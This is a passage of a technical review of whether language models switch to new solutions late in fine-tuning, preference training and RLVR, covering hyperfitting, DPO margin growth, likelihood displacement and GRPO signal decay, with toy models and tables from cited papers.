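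The amount of data also mattered. After 16 passes, a model trained on 1,600 of these solutions scored 35.5%, while one trained on 400 scored 26.1%. The second model also received only a quarter of the updates, so the 9.4-point gap may overstate the effect of having less data. Still, the gap is larger than the 5.8 points that Qwen3-8B lost between 32 and 128 passes in the table. When the solutions came from a much smaller teacher model, the same reduction in data barely lowered the score. The declines in the table could therefore come from having less data, from a harmful late change, or from both.

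A cleaner experiment would train on the same 1,600 answers at a constant learning rate and save checkpoints after 32, 64, 128 and more passes. It would also need several random seeds, since Kopiczko and colleagues used only one. If accuracy changed while the share of fitted tokens stayed at 100%, a late switch would be a serious possibility.

### Learning to finish

Much of the improvement seems to come from models learning to finish their answers. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after a single pass and 89% after 32 passes. This alone raises accuracy, because an unfinished answer usually counts as wrong.

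Kopiczko and colleagues separate the two effects for GPQA, with four attempts at each of 198 questions:

| Passes | Answers | Attempts finished | Attempts correct | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 244 of 792 | 105 | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 488 of 792 | 223 | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 781 of 792 | 317 | 40.6% |

On GPQA, the number of correct attempts triples between one pass and 16, but finished attempts are no more accurate. If the 781 attempts finished after 16 passes had been right 43.0% of the time, the accuracy of finished attempts after one pass, 336 would have been correct. The higher completion rate is therefore enough to explain the entire gain.

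This calculation may underestimate what the models learned. After a single pass, a model probably finishes mainly the easier questions, whereas after 16 passes it finishes nearly all of them. Its reasoning could therefore improve while its success rate on finished questions stays constant, because those questions now include harder ones. Making the single-pass model answer when it reaches the limit would settle this. The scores also vary between evaluations, so small differences are weak evidence. The paper's main results for the same three settings are 11.5%, 20.2% and 34.0%, up to eight points lower than in this table.

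Training on wrong answers worked about as well as training on right ones. Kopiczko and colleagues sorted solutions from Qwen3-8B by whether the final answer was correct and trained a model on each set. After 16 passes, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 29.3% on GPQA and 40.0% on AIME 2024, while the one trained on right solutions scored 23.4% and 37.3%. On AIME 2025 the two were within a point of each other. These results make it less likely that the models were learning new mathematics from the examples. The group suggests that repetition may bring out abilities the pretrained model already had, but does not claim to have found the mechanism.

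Noise in the updates may also contribute. A batch of one answer makes the gradient very noisy, and small batches eventually gave a lower test loss in Vyas and colleagues' experiments with repeated data. This effect, too, should weaken as the model memorizes its answers, because the errors that create the noise shrink.

Ordinary fine-tuning usually stops long before the model has fitted its data. Kopiczko and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's developers made only two or three passes, about as many as the Olmo team. In the table above, two passes leave about a fifth of the training tokens unfitted. Some smaller projects make more passes. LIMO, for example, made 15 over a curated set of reasoning examples, which by the same table would be enough to fit almost all the tokens. Small curated datasets are therefore a better place to look for a late switch than the main fine-tuning stage of a large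 model.

### Hyperfitting

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) deliberately fine-tuned pretrained models far past the usual stopping point. They made 20 passes over 2,000 short texts, which brought the training loss close to zero. They used a very small learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and no weight decay. Afterwards, the models wrote much better continuations of new texts.

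The improvement concerns greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable next token. Ordinary models often get stuck in loops this way. Human judges compared the models' continuations with the original human-written ones. They rated the longer continuations from Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) at least as good as the original 25.6% of the time before the treatment and 42.9% after it. For TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), the figure rose from 4.9% to 34.3%.

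Fewer than 2% of the continuations shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training set, and blocking such runs made little difference to the ratings, so the models were not simply reproducing their training texts. Yet by the usual measure they had become much worse. Llama's average loss on a set of human-written texts rose from about 2.6 to 4.6 nats. The model now assigned very high probability to a single next token, and human writers often chose a different one.

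Carlsson and colleagues argue that hyperfitting is not grokking. The text improved within a few passes over the data, while the training loss was still approaching zero, whereas grokking comes after a long time at low training loss. They also used no weight decay, which many researchers regard as a main cause of grokking. The timing is the better argument, and the one about weight decay is weak because Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked without it. But Carlsson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the two differ, because they have no validation loss that measures the quality of long texts.

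In another experiment relevant to max-margin drift, they trained Llama several times on the same 2,000 texts with the same random seed but in different orders. The resulting models disagreed on the most probable next token about 30% of the time, even when only two texts had swapped places. In a linear classifier, max-margin drift leads to the same final direction whatever the order of the examples. The disagreement shows that the training set alone did not determine the solution, but it does not rule out drift, which can have many end points in a deep network.

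### More than sharper probabilities

If hyperfitting only multiplied all the logits by a constant, the model would be more confident but its solution would be the same. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, tested this explanation on TinyLlama, which they trained for up to 260 passes over 2,000 examples. They divided the original model's logits by about 0.59, which made its predictions as sharp as the hyperfitted model's. They then measured the share of distinct tokens in each model's text, a rough measure of variety.

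| Model | Entropy of predictions (nats) | Share of distinct tokens | Repeated two-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.08 | 0.400 | 0.592 |
| Original, sharpened | 0.88 | 0.397 | 0.604 |
| Hyperfitted | 0.86 | 0.684 | 0.140 |

Sharpening did not increase variety, and with greedy decoding it could not have, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest. The hyperfitted model preferred a different token from the original in 43% of cases. This result is more informative because it shows that training had changed which tokens the model preferred as well as how confident it was.

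Li, Ding and colleagues tested whether hyperfitting had simply taught the model to favour certain words everywhere. They calculated how much it had raised the logits of the 500 most promoted tokens on average, and added a fraction of that increase to the original model's logits. This made the original model's text more repetitive, so the promotion of a token must depend on the context.

Most of the internal change was near the output. The hidden vectors in the first ten layers stayed similar to the originals, but the vectors after the last layer spread over many more dimensions. The group also tried LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. Restricting LoRA to the last five layers worked almost as well as applying it to every layer, although neither version gave TinyLlama as much variety as full fine-tuning.

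The effect varies in strength. In the main experiment, full hyperfitting of Qwen2.5-1.5B raised the share of distinct tokens from 0.315 to 0.434 but barely reduced repetition, from 0.662 to 0.652. Training the same model on news articles raised its variety from 0.37 to 0.78.

The timing of these changes allows for a late switch. In runs with LLaMA-3.2-3B, variety nearly doubled by the 20th pass and typically peaked between passes 80 and 140. The first rise probably overlaps with memorization, since Carlsson and colleagues' models needed about 20 passes to approach zero loss, but the later rise may have come after memorization. To check this, researchers would have to compare the pass at which variety peaked with the pass at which the model first ranked every training token correctly. They could also check whether the cosine margin was still growing between those two passes.

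### Does fine-tuning stay lazy?

The other route to a late switch starts in the lazy regime. In fine-tuning, the linear approximation is around the pretrained weights, so the fixed features are the ones learned in pretraining. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked whether this approximation describes how a model with 100 million or more parameters learns a task from a few dozen examples. They extended neural tangent kernel theory to Adam and tested it on 14 language tasks.

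They found that fine-tuning often behaved like a kernel method when a prompt turned the task into predicting a missing word. To classify a film review, for instance, one can add "It was" and a blank, which the model fills with "great" or "terrible". Chizat and colleagues' criterion suggests why this helps. Training is lazier when the output has to change less, and a pretrained model can already predict the missing word reasonably well.

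Kernel behaviour is not universal, however. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that it was absent in some of Malladi and colleagues' own results. They therefore create it deliberately, by adding a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values $\theta_0$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2.$$

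Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead. For the squared loss, and as long as the outputs change smoothly with the weights, the paper proves that the distance from the pretrained weights is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

after training time $t$. With the penalty, this limit never exceeds $1/\lambda$. Without it, the limit grows in proportion to $t$, so the model is free to leave the neighbourhood of its starting point eventually. That does not mean it will. And even with the penalty, the paper's bound on the difference between the outputs of the real and the linear model grows with time, so it does not guarantee permanent laziness.

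Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters), using LoRA and AdamW. The table shows some of their results on SST-2, a test of whether a model can tell positive sentences from negative ones.

| Penalty λ | Distance from starting weights | Difference from linear model's output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
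| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A strong penalty brings the model closer to its linear approximation, but a weak one moves it further away, even though it keeps the weights closer to their starting values. The measure is also an absolute difference, which is always small for a model that hardly changes. A better test would divide this difference by the change in the model's output, as in the earlier formula for checking a run.

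The accuracy column is more useful for judging late switches. Holding the weights near their pretrained values lowers accuracy very little until the penalty becomes extreme, so the pretrained features are apparently good enough for this task. A model that can already generalize with its initial features does not need to grok. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, grokking requires an initial kernel that suits the task poorly. The best place to look for late feature learning in fine-tuning is therefore a task for which pretraining was bad preparation, such as an invented rule or an unfamiliar notation.

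Measuring the kernel is quite quick in this setting. For one LoRA configuration, computing it on 32 examples took 33 to 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took from three minutes to nearly 13 hours. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed it before training to predict how well a run would go. Computing it again at later checkpoints, especially after the model has fitted its data, would show whether the features had changed.

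### How long would grokking take?

Transformers can grok on reasoning tasks as well as on arithmetic. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic facts learned to combine them only when training continued long after they had fit the training data. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model is different, since the model already has many of the features it needs. Carlsson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet achieved grokking in large pretrained models.

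The fine-tuning experiments above may be too short to rule out a late switch. Power and colleagues' best-known network took about 100 times as long to start generalizing as to fit its training set, and Lyu and colleagues' network took at least ten times as long. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, Olmo3-7B fitted its answers within 32 passes, and the longest run in the table had 128, only four times as many. Song and Ye found that some delays are much shorter, so these runs could have detected a switch only if it came soon after fitting.

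A longer test would be feasible. If a model fits 2,000 short texts in about 20 passes, a run 100 times as long needs 2,000 passes. Li, Ding and colleagues fully fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B for 260 passes in 20.7 hours on a single graphics card. At that rate, 2,000 passes would take about a week.

The test should include runs with weight decay, because the sharp switch in Lyu and colleagues' theorem depends on it. Neither Kopiczko and colleagues nor the two hyperfitting studies used any, and a fine-tuning run with the usual settings covers a tiny fraction of a decay timescale. At 250 updates per pass, 2,000 passes would take 500,000 updates. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a weight decay of 1.0, that would span five decay timescales, which should be enough for a switch like the one in Lyu and colleagues' modular-addition network.

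Such a switch could easily do more harm than good. Over five timescales of full fine-tuning, weight decay would shrink the pretrained weights to less than 1% of their original size, except where updates had rebuilt them. Decay favours small weights that fit the training texts, and training on 2,000 texts does little to preserve the model's knowledge of anything else. LoRA would avoid this problem because it freezes the pretrained weights. Decay then shrinks only the added matrices, which pulls the model back towards its pretrained state, much as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' penalty does. An experiment that used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and tested general knowledge alongside the new task, could therefore detect a harmful switch as well as a helpful one.

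## Preference training on fixed pairs of answers

Preference training comes closer to the setting of the max-margin theorem than any other stage of language model training. The dataset is a finite list of prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and these labels stay fixed. The loss is logistic, so it has the exponential tail that Soudry and colleagues' proof requires.

A large model can often order all the pairs correctly. Each label contains at most one bit, so the labels for a million pairs contain at most a million bits, whereas a model with a billion parameters can store 3.6 billion by Morris and colleagues' estimate. However, no model can match every label if some labels contradict each other. For example, if four raters prefer answer A, a fifth prefers answer B, and the dataset includes all five labels, the best margin is finite (log 4, or about 1.4).

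### The margin in a reward model and in DPO

To build a reward model, developers replace the output layer of a language model with a single vector $u$, known as the head. The score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)=u\cdot h_{x,y}$, where $h_{x,y}$ is the model's final internal vector. These scores can later serve as the objective for reinforcement learning. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

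$$\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad m=r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-).$$

DPO uses the same loss but trains the language model directly, with the margin

$$m=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi(y^-|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right).$$

$\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from the start of this training. The expression in brackets is the preference gap, which measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice, a gap of 10 nats gives a margin of 1.

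If some head orders every pair correctly, doubling its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite head minimizes the loss. The same holds for DPO if the model can keep widening all the margins together, because the probability of a rejected answer can approach zero without reaching it. Without weight decay, the margins therefore keep growing as long as training continues, logarithmically in the case the theorem covers.

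For a single pair with $\beta=0.1$, the numbers are as follows:

| Margin | Preference gap (nats) | Loss | Size of the gradient with respect to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of DPO) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The gradient shrinks by a factor of almost 6,000 as the margin grows from 1 to 10. If plain gradient descent acted on this margin alone, reaching a margin of 5 would take about 56 times as long as reaching 1, and reaching 10 would take about 8,100 times as long. Under Adam, margins can grow much faster.

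### Why the penalty for leaving the reference model fails

DPO is meant to keep the model close to its reference. It derives from an objective that adds up the expected reward and a penalty for moving away from the reference model, with $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty. For a given reward $r$, the best model is

$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this penalty stops working when preferences are certain. DPO assumes that raters prefer A to B with probability $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$, where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. If they always prefer A, the reward difference must be infinite, and the best model never produces B, however large $\beta$ is.

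Preferences can look certain in the data even when they are not. If 80% of people prefer A, a single label still records one answer as the winner and the other as the loser, and even three independent raters would all choose A about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model gives some protection, because developers regularize it and its scores stay finite. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

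Their remedy, called IPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a finite target. With $h$ for the preference gap, it is

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

For $\beta=0.1$, the target is 5 nats. At a gap of 10 nats, the squared loss reduces the gap, while DPO keeps widening it. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability and raters always prefer A. The squared loss then gives A a probability of 62% for $\beta=1$ and 99.3% for $\beta=0.1$, while under DPO it approaches 100% in both cases. In a small experiment with three ranked answers, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained for 18,000 steps with Adam. DPO converged to always choosing the top answer at every penalty strength they tried, but IPO stayed near the reference when the penalty was strong.

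A finite target may be too small to correct a wrong ordering because it is relative to the reference model, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 8 nats and the target is a shift of 5 nats towards the preferred answer, a perfectly trained model still favours the rejected answer by 3.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the squared loss is flawed because it controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. If the target ratio is 3 to 1, probabilities of 60% and 20% fit as well as 3% and 1%, which leave 96% for answers that are not in the dataset. The squared loss removes the pull towards infinite margins that causes max-margin drift, but many solutions still fit the data, and the algorithm's implicit bias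 determines which one training reaches.

### How far real runs go

Published recipes usually stop early. The Olmo team made one pass over its pairs, and *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports training reward models for one or two epochs at most, until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes somewhat longer DPO runs with LoRA on two 14-billion-parameter models, whose accuracy levelled off at the fourth and fifth epochs. These examples may not represent current practice at leading laboratories.

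Overfitting is one reason to stop training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that a reward model's performance on training and validation pairs improved at almost the same rate during the first epoch. After that, only performance on the training pairs kept improving. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) also reports overfitting after one or two epochs, based on the loss on new pairs. Some of this overfitting could be overconfidence from growing margins. Consistent with this, the held-out accuracy in *A Long Way to Go* was not much lower after five epochs.

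The margin does not always grow visibly during a short run. In *Secrets of RLHF*, longer training raised the scores of preferred and rejected answers together and lowered the training loss, but the difference between the scores stayed largely unchanged. Higher scores alone cannot lower a loss that depends only on differences, but the margins of individual pairs can change while their average stays the same. For example, two pairs with margins of −1 and 3 have an average loss of 0.68, while two pairs with the same average margin but individual margins of 1 have an average loss of 0.31.

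The growth is clear in longer runs. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) with DPO for 1,000 epochs on 100 pairs. The table shows the average log-probability of whole answers.

| Epoch | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
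| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The difference grew by 42 nats between epochs 1 and 100, then by another 75 between epochs 100 and 1,000. If growth were logarithmic, the second increase would have been only 21 nats, half the first, because the number of epochs rose tenfold rather than a hundredfold. The faster growth could be due to an adaptive optimizer or to difficult pairs that the model was still learning to order.

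### The falling probability of preferred answers

In the same run, the preferred answers also became less likely, by 61 nats on average. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect likelihood displacement and show that it can occur with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely.

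A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the output vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes". To favor "No" over "Never", training moves the context vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is (−1, −1). A step of that size lowers the logit of "Never" by 4 and that of "No" by 2, but raises that of "Yes" by 2. The logit of "No" falls along with that of "Never" because their vectors are so similar.

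Displacement can make a model much less safe. When Razin, Malladi and colleagues used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose answers had the most similar internal vectors prevented the drop. They also observed displacement with IPO in the single-prompt experiments, as expected, since its loss controls only a ratio.

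This is not a late switch, because the same push that first separates the answers also lowers their probabilities. But those probabilities can keep falling late into training. Between epochs 100 and 1,000 of Sasaki and Sato's run, the log-probability of the preferred answers fell by another 28 nats. A model could therefore rank all its training pairs correctly and then slowly become worse at writing good answers, which would look like misgrokking. Plotting the log-probability of the preferred answers next to the margin would help identify this cause.

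### Explicit and implicit reward models

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) apply the max-margin theorem directly to preference training. They compare an explicit reward model, which has a linear head, with an implicit one, which scores answers by their log-probabilities as DPO does. Their theorem assumes that the internal vectors stay fixed, that every training answer is one token long, and that both models can order all the training pairs correctly.

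Under these assumptions, the explicit model is a linear classifier on the differences $h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}$. By Soudry and colleagues' result, the direction of its head converges to the max-margin direction $u^*$. After some finite time, the model correctly orders all the new pairs that $u^*$ orders correctly in a finite test set. The implicit model's margin depends only on the logits of the two answers, so training changes only the output vectors of tokens in the training pairs. The implicit model therefore never does better than chance on answers made of new tokens.

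To test the prediction, the group trained models to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, without fixing the internal vectors. Both the explicit and the implicit models ordered the original answers perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. The max-margin direction ordered the paraphrases correctly in every case for instruction-tuned models and in about 97% of cases for base models.

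These results fit the theorem, but they do not show that the trained heads had reached the max-margin direction, since many other directions could order the paraphrases correctly. The comparison is also between two kinds of model rather than early and late checkpoints of one model. In experiments on ordinary preference data with models of up to eight billion parameters, explicit models did better on paraphrases and translations. Implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics.

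### Is there a late change of solution?

Sasaki and Sato extend the max-margin argument to a whole language model trained with DPO. They assume that the model stays in the lazy regime and that its initial features separate the pairs. The change in the weights then converges to the max-margin direction, which depends only on the hardest pairs. As evidence, they added up each pair's gradient weight over training. With 1,000 pairs, the top 10% accounted for 11% of the total after one epoch. This share rose to 40–44% after 1,000 epochs for two GPT-2 models, and to 44–52% after only three epochs for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

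Max-margin drift would produce this concentration, but the concentration is weak evidence of drift. In any logistic model, a pair contributes less once the model orders it correctly, so pairs that take longer to learn end up with a larger share. A few mislabelled pairs that the model never learned would also produce it.

Sasaki and Sato's check of their theory contains a better test. They used the actual change in GPT-2's weights to calculate the smallest margin over 100 pairs in the linear approximation, divided by the length of that change. A positive value, which their bound requires, means that the initial features separate these pairs. If the value kept rising after the model had fitted the pairs, that would be direct evidence of drift, but they report it for only one point in training. *Position* suggests a similar test for a reward model, which compares the direction of the final layer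 with that of a separately trained max-margin classifier after the training error reaches zero.

A sudden switch would probably require the features to change as well. DPO meets one condition of Lyu and colleagues' theorem, since every margin is zero when the model starts as a copy of its reference. In Chizat and colleagues' terms, $\beta$ is an output multiplier, so a large $\beta$ makes a lazy start more likely. A margin of 5 requires a preference gap of 50 nats with $\beta=0.1$ but 500 nats with $\beta=0.01$, so with the smaller $\beta$ the weights are more likely to leave the lazy regime before the model has fitted the pairs.

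Two other conditions are harder to meet. Grokking requires initial features that suit the task poorly, but in the agreement experiment the pretrained features already generalized almost perfectly. Weight decay also has very little time to act, as in supervised fine-tuning.

Researchers have reported abrupt changes in DPO as a setting varies, but not over training time. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained separate copies of Mistral-7B for 200 steps with 13 values of the setting $\beta$. The models' average score on just three logic questions was positive only at a few values near 0.01, and results near the boundaries varied with the random seed.

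In another experiment, 200 steps at $\beta=0.02$ followed by 200 at 0.01 gave worse logic scores than 200 steps at 0.01 alone. Pollanen interprets this as lasting damage from the higher $\beta$. But the first model's objective changed partway through, and it trained for twice as long. A run of 400 steps at 0.01 would show whether longer training was enough to cause the decline.

No one seems to have published an example of a late switch in preference training, but few experiments could have detected one. Ordinary runs stop within a few epochs. Sasaki and Sato trained for 1,000 epochs, but they tracked the training pairs and did not report accuracy on new pairs over time. Repeating their runs with held-out pairs would take little compute for a model as small as GPT-2, and adding a version with strong weight decay would also test for the sharp switch in Lyu and colleagues' theorem.

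## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

RLVR has no fixed list of answers to fit, so the closest equivalent of interpolation is solving every training prompt on every attempt. Any further change depends on how much training signal remains under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm.

### How GRPO compares answers

For a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, with rewards $r_i$ of 1 or 0, GRPO computes an advantage for each answer:

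$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can move the model. If seven of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group has no effect.

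*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the gradient depends only on whether an answer is correct, not on how the model divides its probability among the correct answers. Many different models can therefore earn the maximum reward, and the implicit bias of training determines which one it produces.

### A model with one logit

A toy model, derived here rather than taken from a published analysis, shows how quickly the signal fades. The model has a single weight $z$ and answers its only prompt correctly with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expected reward is $p$, so the exact policy gradient is

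$$\frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p).$$

When the model is almost always right, this is close to $e^{-z}$. The gradient of the logistic loss has the same tail, so under plain gradient ascent $z$ grows like $\log t$, as the margin does in Soudry and colleagues' theorem. Suk and Duan (2026) prove a general version for a single prompt in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*. The gradient is $p(1-p)$ times what they call the gradient gap, which is the difference between the average log-probability gradients of right and wrong answers. In the toy model, the gap is 1.

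GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this as weighting each prompt by the inverse of the standard deviation, whereas REINFORCE, the classical policy gradient method, gives every prompt a weight of 1. In the toy model, the gradient becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which shrinks like $e^{-z/2}$. The logit then grows like $2\log t$, which is twice as fast as with REINFORCE but still logarithmic.

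The result changes again for the small groups used in practice. A group contains both outcomes with probability $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. When it does, the step in $z$ is proportional to the standard deviation within that group.

| Success rate | Exact gradient | Divided by exact standard deviation | Average GRPO step, groups of 8 | Groups with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 99% |
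| 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.026 | 7.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 0.032 | 0.0026 | 0.8% |

The square-root rule holds only while most groups contain at least one error. Once errors are rarer than that, the average step is about $\sqrt{G-1}\,(1-p)$, so it shrinks like $e^{-z}$.

Some software, including the Olmo team's, discards groups whose answers all succeed or all fail. If it then keeps generating answers until the batch is full, the average step in the toy model stays near 0.33 however high the success rate, and $z$ grows steadily with the number of updates. But finding one group with both outcomes takes about 13 generated groups at 99% success and 125 at 99.9%, so $z$ still grows logarithmically with the number of answers generated.

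The toy model leaves out clipping, Adam and the influence of prompts on each other. Adam can make logits grow faster, as it does with a classifier's margins.

### Sudden jumps in reward

The factor $p(1-p)$ is also small when the model almost always fails. Supervised training doesn't have this problem, because the gradient of the logistic loss is largest on the examples that the model gets most wrong.

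This can make smooth learning look like a sudden jump. With the exact gradient and a learning rate of 1, the toy model takes about 905 steps to go from 0.1% success to 1%, but only 216 to go from 1% to 99%. A chart of the reward would be almost flat for four fifths of the run and then rise sharply, although neither the objective nor the algorithm's bias has changed. Dividing the gradient by the reward's exact standard deviation shortens the two phases to about 43 and 39 steps.

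Exploration matters because the model has to produce a correct answer before it can learn from one. If 0.1% of its answers are correct, about one in 125 groups of eight contains a correct answer, but if one in a million is correct, only about one group in 125,000 does. The length of the plateau then depends largely on luck. A higher sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, may help it find a correct answer sooner.

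A prompt can also become easier because of what the model learns from other prompts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable early in an ordinary run.

To find the cause of a jump, researchers could sample thousands of answers to the same prompt from checkpoints saved during the plateau. A success rate that climbed from 0.1% to 1% before the jump would suggest the same slow start as in the toy model. If no sampled answers were correct until shortly before the jump, a lucky discovery or learning from other prompts would be more likely. None of these would be a late switch, because the model had not yet learned to solve the prompt.

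### Which correct answers survive

Late in training, the model's choice among correct answers can keep changing even when the reward is almost at its maximum. Suppose a prompt has two correct solutions, with probabilities of 30% and 20%, and one wrong answer, with a probability of 50%. Each has its own logit. With exact policy gradient updates, a correct solution's logit rises in proportion to the solution's current probability, so the more common solution gains probability faster.

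The more common solution starts with 60% of the total probability of correct answers. Its share rises to 70% when the model's success rate reaches 91%, to 80% at 98%, and to 90% at 99.8%. Dividing by the standard deviation scales the whole gradient for the prompt by one number, so it changes how fast the share rises but not what the share is at a given success rate.

Like max-margin drift, this process continues more and more slowly after the model has nearly solved the task. But the same bias acts from the first step, so it is not a switch.

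Other algorithms can have a different bias. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) studies a method that trains a second model, the critic, to estimate future rewards. The paper proves that a simple version of this method is biased towards optimal policies with high entropy, which keep their choices varied, even without an explicit bonus for variety. It treats the policy update as mirror descent. In the example above, a mirror-descent update adds the same amount to the logits of both correct solutions, so their shares stay at 60% and 40%.

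Their theorem covers policies with fixed linear features, but a language model learns its features and GRPO has no critic. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that GRPO keeps answers varied, and the toy example suggests that GRPO does not.

### Training on a single problem

The strongest candidate for a late switch in RLVR comes from training on a single problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model generated eight answers per copy. Training on one geometry problem raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after training on 1,209 problems.

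The model learned to solve its single training problem before step 100, but its scores on other problems kept improving. Training on an algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail raised the average score by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Training on the geometry problem raised it by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang, Yang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization.

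These figures probably overstate the late gains. Both periods end at the checkpoint with the best average test score, out of about 100 saved during the run. The second period also starts at step 500, although training accuracy had levelled off by step 100.

Better formatting explains much of the early improvement but not the late one. The benchmark software looks for the final answer inside a box, and the untrained model used a box in only 60% of its answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. In the run with the sail problem, that share had reached 97% by step 60, when accuracy was 69.8%. By step 1,860 the share had fallen to 94%, but accuracy had risen to 74.0%. This gain of 21 questions is modest for one run but in line with the other benchmarks.

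The late gains do not appear in every model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got worse after about 100 steps of training on one problem, but it improved for longer when trained on four or 16. Almost every run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse before step 200.

### Is it grokking?

Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that it is not, because the improvement comes mainly from the policy gradient rather than weight decay. They trained on the sail problem with different parts of the objective switched on: the policy gradient, weight decay, a penalty for moving away from the starting model (the KL penalty) and a bonus for varied predictions (the entropy bonus). The table gives the best score in each run, chosen separately for each benchmark.

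| Parts of the objective | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Entropy bonus alone | 63.4% | 8.8% |
| Policy gradient alone | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Policy gradient and weight decay | 71.4% | 16.3% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| Policy gradient and entropy bonus | 75.6% | 17.1% |
| All four | 74.8% | 17.5% |

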